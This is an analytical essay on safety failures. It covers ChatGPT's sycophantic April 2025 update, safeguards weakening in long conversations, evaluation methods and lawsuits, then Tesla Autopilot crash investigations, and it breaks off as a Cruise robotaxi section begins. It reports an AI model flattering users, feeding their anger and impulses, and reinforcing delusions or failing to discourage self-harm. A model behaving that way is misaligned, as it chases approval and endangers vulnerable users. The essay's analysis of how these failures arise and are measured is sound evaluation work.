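In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged two serious faults in ChatGPT. An April update caused the chatbot to flatter its users. Separately, its safeguards for people in distress sometimes weakened as conversations grew longer. OpenAI's changes to the model mostly caused the flattery. The weakened safeguards are closer to a failure caused by inputs alone, because the same model could answer a first message well and a much later one badly.

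### The update that flattered users

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was behaving badly. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides paying compliments, it validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

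The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes give higher ratings to agreeable replies.

Before launching the update, OpenAI scored the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its published model guidelines discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. The company weighed the testers' concerns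 against the good results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test did expose the new model to real users' messages, so OpenAI had the right inputs, but it had no good way to notice what was wrong with the replies. It judged such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had just begun to use in training. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the good result was weak evidence that its replies were good.

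Users did not change over that weekend, so the change in the model must have been the main cause of the sycophancy. A slower shift in inputs made the sycophancy more dangerous. OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year before, and that it had not made this use a primary focus. Flattery could do far more damage when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication than when someone wants a spreadsheet formula. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health.

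Restoring the old version did not remove the problem entirely. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the main GPT-5 model with the latest GPT-4o on a new sycophancy test, where lower scores are better. GPT-5 scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the test result alone might overstate the improvement. Early measurements on live traffic are more convincing. They showed that sycophancy was 69 percent lower in responses to free users and 75 percent lower in responses to paying users.

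### Why a safeguard can wear down

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* in response to what it called heartbreaking cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises. OpenAI said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, but after many more messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened. Microsoft had capped the length of Bing's conversations, whereas OpenAI relied on break reminders and further training.

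As with Bing Chat, the input grows with every exchange, so single-message tests cover only the first reply. If most safety training examples are also short, which seems likely, the safety of later replies depends on how well that training carries over to longer inputs.

Let p_k be the probability that the kth reply is harmful, given that the earlier ones were not. The probability of at least one harmful reply in n is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). If p_k is 1 in 10,000 for every reply, a conversation with 100 replies has about a 1 percent chance of containing a harmful one. If p_k starts at 1 in 10,000 and rises by that amount with each reply, p_100 is 1 percent, and the conversation has about a 40 percent chance of containing a harmful reply. A single-message test would give the same result in both cases because it measures only p_1.

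Earlier messages can also change what a request means. An ordinary factual question may be dangerous to answer if the user mentioned suicide forty messages earlier, and the model has to connect the two. In other conversations, no single reply is clearly wrong. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language in chatbot conversations, warns that individually benign replies can together reinforce a delusion. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which tested models on virtual patients, similarly argues that comforting replies can gradually make a patient dependent on the chatbot. A grader who looked at those replies one at a time might pass them all.

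### Replaying real conversations

The best outside evidence on conversation length is *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and other psychological harm while using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. They cut the histories into stretches of up to 20 messages and had a different model write the next reply, as in OpenAI's simulation of deployment. Another model then judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviors, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

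To measure the effect of length, Moore and colleagues added earlier messages from the same conversation. With 350 more messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. A model might be copying bad replies already in the longer history, so they controlled for how often the same behavior had appeared earlier. An extra 100 messages still increased delusion-related behavior by about 4 percentage points and made models discourage harm less often, also by about 4 points. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

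The same experiment can separate the effects of changes in the input from those of changes in the model, which is hard to do with public incidents. On identical conversations, GPT-4o showed delusion-related behavior in 50.3 percent of cases, the older GPT-4 Turbo in 32.3 percent, and the much newer GPT-5.4 in 15.6 percent. The choice of model therefore made a large difference, but newer models did not always do better than older ones.

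These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers picked harmful stretches of conversation from a small group of people, and their automated judge matched human labels only about 78 percent of the time. Each tested model was also continuing a conversation that another chatbot had conducted. A better model talking to the user from the start might have steered them elsewhere by the tenth message, or it might have failed in a different way.

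*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety on the first turn does not reliably predict behavior in long conversations. It also notes that existing multi-turn tests commonly stop after three to ten turns, which would barely cover the long conversations OpenAI was worried about.

### Small percentages of a very large user base

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 percent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT, a group that overlaps with the other two.

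OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare, but by February 2026 more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October percentages still held, 0.15 percent would be about 1.35 million people a week, and 0.07 percent about 630,000. If ChatGPT mishandled conversations with one in a hundred of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would affect about 13,500 people a week.

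The percentages are uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged. If a detector wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce a figure of 0.1 percent, two thirds of the reported number, even if nobody were suicidal. Missed cases would make the estimate too low.

Random sampling would be a poor way to test for these conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a random 10,000 messages would include about five, and probably fewer from late in a long chat. OpenAI therefore also builds tests from difficult cases. On its mental health test, the October version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 92 percent of the time, up from 27 percent for the August version. GPT-5's score for self-harm and suicide rose from 77 to 91 percent. On a new set of difficult long conversations, OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable.

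The improvement is probably real, but the rise from 27 to 92 percent overstates it. OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the starting score was bound to be low. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, they found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired replies, a smaller but still respectable gain. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

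OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that its tests for mental health and emotional reliance did not exist when the August version launched. OpenAI ran them on that version afterward. In May it had admitted that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process, and three months later it released GPT-5, a major new model, before that had changed. The GPT-5 system card did say that the company was working on such tests and that the problem was hard to measure, partly because it appeared to be uncommon.

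### Tests with simulated users

A fixed transcript cannot show how a conversation would have developed from the model's own replies. For its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026), OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model writes, so the conversation can develop in different ways. OpenAI graded every reply from the model rather than only the last one.

GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 on self-harm in these tests, slightly below its predecessor's 0.920. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) listed scores of 0.924 for GPT-5.3 Instant, 0.976 for its predecessor and 0.913 for GPT-5.5 Instant. The predecessor's score changed between the two documents by about as much as it exceeded its successors' scores in the second, so it is hard to be confident that self-harm safety got worse. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in trials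 with live users, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

These scores would also be lower if OpenAI counted whole conversations instead of single replies. A score of 0.913 means that about 9 percent of replies broke OpenAI's policies. If failures were independent, only 16 percent of 20-reply conversations would have none. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the real share higher, but it can't be calculated from the published score. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so these figures don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use.

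OpenAI has since worked on risks that build gradually. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it reported that safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50 percent. The text doesn't give the starting rate, so the rise could be from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90. The company also introduced short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next, since someone can mention suicide in one conversation and ask a related question in another. By September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included tests in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent but the whole conversation can, and OpenAI reported significant gains on them.

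### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe despite knowing its dangers, and describes sycophancy as a "design feature". On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and having it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and keep talking. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm. The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT operates, penalties and damages.

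No court had tested these allegations when the states made them. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* noted that OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in past lawsuits. In February, OpenAI had asked people to reserve judgment on the private suits over mental health, saying that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. It replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", though no system could be perfect (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Even with that average, a small number of teenagers could be talking to it for hours, and they would be the most exposed to safeguards that weaken in long conversations.

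The April episode mostly suggests that OpenAI did not want ChatGPT to flatter people, since its own guidelines discouraged sycophancy and it withdrew the update within days. If OpenAI had wanted the flattery, it would have been a product decision rather than a failure that its tests missed. However, OpenAI had trained the model on users' approval and overrode its testers' doubts because users liked the result, so the states' broader complaint about its incentives has some basis.

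Florida also cites the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. The original complaint in that case has the same date as OpenAI's August statement. Florida alleges that ChatGPT helped Raine plan his death and never refused to take part in the discussions. That would differ from the failure OpenAI described, in which ChatGPT responds correctly at first but goes wrong after many messages. OpenAI's general admission makes it more plausible that safeguards failed in a case like this, but it cannot establish what happened or what caused the death. Reading the full conversations in order could at least show whether the safeguards weakened over time or were missing from the start.

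## Tesla Autopilot, crossing trailers and stationary emergency vehicles

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed and steering while a human driver supervises. Its Traffic-Aware Cruise Control feature holds the speed the driver has chosen unless it detects a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane, in which case it follows that vehicle at a fixed time gap. The cars in the early crashes used a camera and a radar sensor to detect vehicles ahead. A second feature, Autosteer, detects the lane markings and steers the car between them.

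Together these make a Level 2 system on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, found more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features in one owner's manual (*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, 2020). Whenever a driver switched Autopilot on, the car also displayed a reminder to keep both hands on the wheel. However, drivers could switch it on along any road where the system detected lane markings.

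Teslas with Autopilot on repeatedly had serious crashes when a truck crossed their path or a vehicle was stopped in their lane. These crashes are better documented than most chatbot failures because the cars logged their speed, steering and warnings, and federal investigators obtained the logs. Much less is publicly known about what Tesla had tested.

### Delray Beach, March 2019

At 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, a Tesla Model 3 ran under the side of a semitrailer on a divided highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its 50-year-old driver, who was on his usual route to work. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs and video.

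The Tesla's driver switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the crash, at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone, and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before it. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no force from his hands on the steering wheel. A truck pulling a trailer was leaving a farm's driveway. Its driver slowed at the stop sign but didn't fully stop, then pulled across the highway at about 11 mph. Neither the Tesla nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the truck, and the car gave no warning. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof, and coasted to a stop about 1,680 feet away.

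Security footage shows another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash. The truck then began to cross, with the Tesla roughly 400 feet away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 380 feet to stop from 69 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action, which seems right, though the margin was small.

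The car also had automatic emergency braking, meant to keep it from running into the back of another vehicle. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed this braking for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speeds. The system braked only when the radar and the camera both detected the same threat. According to Tesla, the vision system did not detect and track the truck consistently, and its detections never matched the radar's. Autopilot's cruise control could also brake, but only for a slower vehicle that it had detected ahead. It detected none, so it held 69 mph until the impact.

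Requiring two sensors to agree works well for familiar hazards. Suppose each sensor detects 95 percent of real hazards and wrongly reports a hazard in one of every 1,000 harmless scenes. If their errors are independent, requiring agreement reduces false alarms to one in a million harmless scenes and still catches about 90 percent of hazards. But if an unfamiliar shape lowers the camera's detection rate to 20 percent, the car will brake for only 19 percent of such hazards, and even a perfect radar could not raise that above 20 percent. A test that used only the backs of cars would measure the 90 percent rate and miss the drop to 19 percent.

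The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention, which it said was caused by overreliance on automation. It also faulted Tesla for a design that let the driver disengage from driving and for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was meant for. The manual described those conditions as limited-access highways without cross traffic, though Tesla disputes that such limits apply to a Level 2 system. The highway had 34 side roads and driveways joining it in the five-mile stretch around the crash.

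### Williston and Warrenton

A very similar crash had happened nearly three years earlier, on May 7, 2016, near Williston, Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* describes how a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S. The Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown, died when the car went under the trailer. Autopilot was on and set to 74 mph, and neither Brown nor the car braked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, calculated in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) that the trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds.

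Tesla said after Brown's crash that the car had failed to perceive a white trailer against a brightly lit sky. That explanation is fairly narrow and could not apply to the Delray Beach crash, which happened just before dawn at an unlit intersection. NHTSA gave a broader explanation. The camera in Brown's car used a chip from the supplier Mobileye, which classified targets with the help of a large set of images of vehicles from behind. The side of a trailer did not count as a true target in that set. The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the trailer was moving across its path. The Delray Beach car was a newer model whose vision system may have learned from different images, but Tesla had still designed its emergency braking for front-to-rear collisions.

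Engineers had known about this weakness for years. In a project sponsored by NHTSA, the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium of carmakers, tested automatic braking and reported in 2011 that no setting let the systems respond reliably to a vehicle crossing straight in front of them. The systems usually recognized the target very late or not at all. After Brown's death, NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers whether this had changed, and none reported braking designed for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year. The agency also drove a Model S and a Mercedes at a realistic dummy car on a test track. Both cars avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to crossing targets.

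NHTSA closed that investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, because the braking had performed as designed. For emergency braking alone, the Williston crash involved a known limitation rather than a failure that tests had missed. But Tesla relied on drivers to make up for that limitation, and braking tests on a track cannot show whether drivers would keep watching closely enough to do so.

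The third crash, also fatal, happened in July 2023 on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. A 2023 Model Y traveling at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the site, and its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concludes that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. The document does not explain what the car's sensors detected, so the technical cause could differ from those of the earlier crashes, although the road scene was much the same as in Williston seven years before.

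### Stopped vehicles and the Culver City fire truck

Tesla could defend itself over the crossing-truck crashes by citing its manual, which advised against using Autopilot on roads like those. But stopped vehicles can appear on any road, including the highways Tesla intended Autopilot for.

On the morning of January 22, 2018, a Model S was in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. Firefighters were dealing with an earlier crash on the other side of the freeway and had parked their truck diagonally across the carpool lane, with its emergency lights on. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the Tesla was following a large SUV or pickup at about 21 mph. Three to four seconds before the crash, the SUV or pickup moved right around the fire truck. The Tesla's cruise control then detected no vehicle ahead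 and accelerated toward its set speed of 80 mph. The car gave a collision warning 0.49 seconds before impact and hit the fire truck at about 31 mph. The fire truck was empty, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

Three seconds before impact, the Tesla had enough room to stop. It was roughly 115 feet from the fire truck and traveling at 21 mph. Stopping from speed v at a steady deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, so moderate braking (about 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity) would have stopped the car in around 50 feet. When the warning came, the car was about 22 feet away and traveling at close to 30 mph. Even an emergency stop from that speed takes nearly 40 feet.

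Stopped objects are hard for driver-assistance systems to handle because most of them are harmless. A moving car's radar picks up reflections from road signs, bridges, guardrails and parked cars, and older radars could not reliably tell whether such an object was in the car's lane, beside it or above it. A system that braked for all of them would brake needlessly several times on an ordinary trip, and sudden braking on a highway can itself cause a crash. Designers therefore commonly gave little weight to stationary reflections unless the camera confirmed a vehicle. A lead car that brakes to a halt is easier to handle because the system has already been tracking it as a moving vehicle.

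In Culver City, the vehicle ahead had hidden the stationary fire truck. Specialists call this a "cut-out scenario". The system had only a few seconds to detect and classify the truck, and a fire truck parked at an angle doesn't look much like the back of a car. The NTSB could not obtain the camera's data, so it isn't known which sensor failed to detect the truck.

Carmakers tested their systems on stopped vehicles. NHTSA's standard tests included driving up to one from behind, and the Model S it tested after Williston avoided a crash in most of the rear-end scenarios. But the standard tests did not include a lead vehicle that moved aside at the last moment. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating program, tested such cut-outs in 2018, when it evaluated driver assistance in ten models, including the Model S. It found that these challenged the systems, and that several models performed inadequately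 against stationary vehicles.

Tesla already knew about the problem and warned in the Model S manual that the cruise control "may not brake/decelerate for stationary vehicles", especially when the car was going over 50 mph and the vehicle it was following moved out of the way. The Culver City crash happened almost exactly this way, except that the car was going under 25 mph when the vehicle ahead moved aside. The driver told investigators that he had received a manual but had not read it.

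The cruise control made the same error two months later in Mountain View, California, treating a failure to detect anything ahead as an open road. Autosteer first steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the highway and an exit ramp. The cruise control then no longer detected the vehicle it had been following, so it accelerated from 62 mph toward a set speed of 75. The car hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone.

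### Sixteen crashes with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles

By the summer of 2021, NHTSA had identified 11 crashes in which Teslas hit vehicles at first-responder scenes, causing 17 injuries and one death. It opened an investigation with *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). Most of these crashes happened after dark, and the scenes had features such as flashing lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board and traffic cones, according to the agency's description in SiliconANGLE's *Upgraded investigation into Telsa’s Autopilot system could result in a recall* (2022).

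NHTSA later removed one crash from this group because the struck vehicle had been parked out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analyzes the resulting 16 crashes, which include collisions with road-maintenance trucks as well as emergency vehicles. The collision warning came on just before impact in most of them, and emergency braking intervened in about half, so the cars often detected the obstacle, but too late. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact.

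In the crashes for which NHTSA had video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds. All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, so restricting Autopilot to those highways would not have prevented any of them.

These crashes cannot show whether emergency vehicles are harder for Autopilot than other stopped vehicles. NHTSA picked them because they involved emergency scenes, and it had no count of the scenes that Teslas passed safely. Flashing lights in the dark might interfere with camera-based detection, and Tesla sent out a software update to improve its detection of emergency lights in low light. NHTSA asked for details of that update in October 2021. But the Culver City crash occurred in daylight, and a broken-down van in the same place would probably have caused the same problem. The failure class is more likely to be stationary vehicles in general,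 particularly those that come into view late or have an unusual shape.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

In June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22002. By the end, the agency had reviewed all 956 crashes it had gathered in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use at the time or shortly before. It studied the 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using video, data recorders and logs. For the 510 from the following year, it relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some.

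NHTSA then set aside 489 crashes. In these, the evidence was too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot had not been on, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the case, sorts the remaining 467 into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path.
- In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for example on a wet surface.
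- In 111, the driver had apparently turned off Autosteer by accident while moving the steering wheel, and the car drifted out of its lane with the cruise control still on.

The frontal group covers crashes into crossing trucks and stopped vehicles, but the published totals do not separate them. This group had 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, and the other two groups had none. This fits NHTSA's explanation that when neither the car nor the driver reacts, the car hits the obstacle at close to full speed.

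For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. It was at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten in 40, two to five in 42, and less than two in 8. The hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 59 crashes, or 54 percent. A car traveling at 65 mph covers nearly 480 feet in five seconds. NHTSA could identify the driver's response in 135 crashes. The driver did not brake, or began braking less than a second before impact, in 82 percent of these, and the same was true of steering in 78 percent.

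This is good evidence that many of the drivers were not watching the road. It is weaker evidence about how often Autopilot leads to crashes, because NHTSA started from known crashes and did not count the hazards that cars and drivers handled properly. The closing document describes the frontal group as crashes in which an attentive driver had adequate time to respond. If NHTSA used that as a condition for including a crash, the condition partly explains the long visibility times. A vehicle can also be in view for eight seconds before it is clearly stationary.

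NHTSA could not calculate a crash rate. Tesla learned of crashes automatically only when a car had a cellular connection and an intact antenna, and mostly only when an airbag or a similar device deployed. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of police-reported crashes in the US. Other carmakers relied mainly on customers to report crashes, so comparing raw counts would be unfair to Tesla, which had better data than most. The agency said it based its finding of a defect on the circumstances of the crashes, not simply on their number.

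### The driver as part of the system

Tesla says the driver is responsible. The Associated Press (2024) reported that the company tells owners that Autopilot cannot drive the car by itself, despite its name, and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla also argued in a statement to Fortune (2019) that its own quarterly data showed that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance.

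Tesla's design relied on the driver to handle whatever the car missed, so the car and driver had to be safe as a combined system. An attentive driver could have prevented nearly all of these crashes or made them less severe, but that does not show that Autopilot was adequate. A test of the combined system has to include drivers as they behave after months of uneventful trips.

Suppose, for illustration, that an unassisted driver fails to react to 1 in 10,000 hazards, and that a car with driver assistance misses 1 in 100. If the driver stays equally alert with the assistance on, the driver and the car will both miss 1 hazard in a million. If the driver relaxes and overlooks 5 percent of the hazards that the car misses, both will miss 5 in 10,000, five times the unassisted rate. Track tests of the car would produce the same result in both cases. A more reliable car could even increase the number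 of hazards that both miss for a while, because drivers who almost never need to intervene have less reason to keep watching.

The NTSB wrote in its Delray Beach report that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that require passive vigilance. Tesla monitored its drivers by measuring small turning forces on the steering wheel. After the Williston crash, the NTSB objected that a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. Brown, the driver in that crash, had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, according to New Equipment Digest.

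Tesla's monitoring also let drivers keep their hands off the wheel for long periods. In the Delray Beach car, the first visual alert came after 60 seconds at 25 mph, about 25 seconds at 69 mph and 10 seconds at 90 mph. At 69 mph, the car would travel almost half a mile before the alert. No alert was due during the 7.7 seconds before the crash. The older car in Culver City allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel at speeds between 8 and 25 mph. During the Culver City trip, Autopilot was on for 29 minutes and the car detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds. In roughly the last 14 minutes of the trip, the car displayed four visual alerts and sounded one audible warning, and each time the driver could clear the alert by briefly applying force to the wheel.

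More frequent alerts might not have been enough. NHTSA had detailed data for 11 of the 16 crashes with emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel before impact, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before it. Nine of the cars gave no alert before the final minute. Most of these drivers seem to have met the monitoring system's requirements without paying enough attention to the road.

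In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers find better ways to sense whether a driver is engaged. The other five replied with their plans. Tesla did not officially respond, but it gave the NTSB a diagram showing the more frequent alerts it had introduced after the Williston crash and a lockout for drivers who received too many.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that did so much of the driving. A Tesla driver who tried to adjust the steering by hand met resistance and then switched Autosteer off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed on their own. Tesla's design could discourage drivers from staying involved. NHTSA added that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver isn't in control, though the Culver City driver told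 investigators that the name was inaccurate.

Tesla's safety statistics don't establish whether Autopilot makes driving safer. The company usually reported miles driven per crash in which an airbag or similar device deployed, which leaves out most crashes. Drivers also tend to use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, with or without driver assistance. A fair comparison would match the roads, the weather and the age of the cars. Autopilot might still be safer overall, since it could prevent some crashes by tired or distracted drivers, but that would not excuse a specific and avoidable pattern of fatal crashes.

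In 2022 NHTSA wrote that a driver's misuse of a vehicle does not rule out a defect, particularly if the misuse is foreseeable from the design. This is a more sensible standard than Tesla's. A driver who looks away for eight seconds is at fault, but a carmaker that sells driver assistance to two million people can be certain that many of them will do it. A Florida jury took a somewhat similar view in 2025 when it held Tesla partly liable for a death in the Benavides case.

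### The recall and the crashes after it

NHTSA presented its findings to Tesla in meetings that began in October 2023. On December 12, Tesla filed recall 23V838 for 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla conceded in the filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". However, it made clear that it disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek (2024).

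The remedy was a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists its five parts:

- An optional setting let drivers switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk. With this setting, steering by accident would turn off both Autosteer and the cruise control, and the car would slow noticeably.
- Off highways, the car demanded more attention from the driver when it approached traffic controls.
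- Monitoring became stricter in the moments after a driver switched Autopilot on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the alerts became larger and appeared higher on the screen.

None of these changed how the car detected trucks or stopped vehicles, so the recall addressed only how drivers used the system. The stricter monitoring at the start might have helped in Delray Beach, where the car stopped detecting the driver's hands about two seconds after he switched on Autosteer. The second change probably would not have helped, because no traffic signals controlled that stretch of highway and the stop sign was on the truck's side road. Drivers could still use Autopilot on roads like that one after the recall.

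On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had accidentally overridden the steering. NHTSA had recorded no injuries in any of them.

The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate any of the three types, but they are not enough to measure how well it worked. In the last year of its study, NHTSA placed 216 crashes in the same three groups, or 18 a month. Twenty crashes in the four and a half months after the recall works out to between four and five a month. The two rates are hard to compare because the new count was preliminary, cars received the update at different times, and NHTSA may not yet have heard of every crash. A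 proper comparison needs the miles driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and NHTSA requested those figures from Tesla in its letter.

In NHTSA's own tests, engineers found that when the camera (presumably the one that faces the driver) was obscured, warnings began no sooner or later with the new software than with the old. They also found that drivers could switch off the single-pull setting while the car was moving, and on cars already on the road it was off unless the owner turned it on. Tesla also adjusted the sensitivity of the stricter initial monitoring after the recall, and NHTSA wanted to know why.

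According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the update by the end of 2025. In the recall query, an August 2024 memo from NHTSA (2024) recorded that Tesla had received more time to answer part of the letter. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after first questioning the remedy, the agency had apparently not published a conclusion on whether it worked.

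Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal US crashes in federal filings in November. Tesla reported that a driver-assistance system was engaged in each, but the redacted records do not show whether it was Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, the company's more capable system. Nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can therefore tell whether these deaths have any bearing on the recall.

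Driver-assistance systems other than Tesla's have also hit stopped vehicles. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that NHTSA opened an investigation on September 21, 2026 into comma.ai, a startup whose devices add driver assistance to ordinary cars. In five crashes, cars fitted with the devices ran into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. One of the cars, a Toyota in Louisiana, hit a first responder's vehicle on a highway. NHTSA's early review suggests that the software, openpilot, may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead. Comma.ai advertises that openpilot can drive for hours without intervention, but its fine print requires the driver to be ready to take over at all times.

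## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, October 2023

A robotaxi has no driver to notice what the car misses or decide what to do after a crash. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet. She suffered serious injuries.

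Cruise's cars were Level 4 on SAE's scale, meaning they drove themselves within a defined set of conditions. The company had carried passengers in San Francisco without drivers since 2021 and had state permission to charge for rides. The car that dragged the pedestrian had no one inside. Remote assistants in Arizona could connect to it but did not watch it continuously.

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines from both investigations and criticized the car's design at each step. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis omits much technical detail. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's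 Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, complained that it conceals even the number of cameras on the car. The published timings are still precise enough to follow the crash closely.

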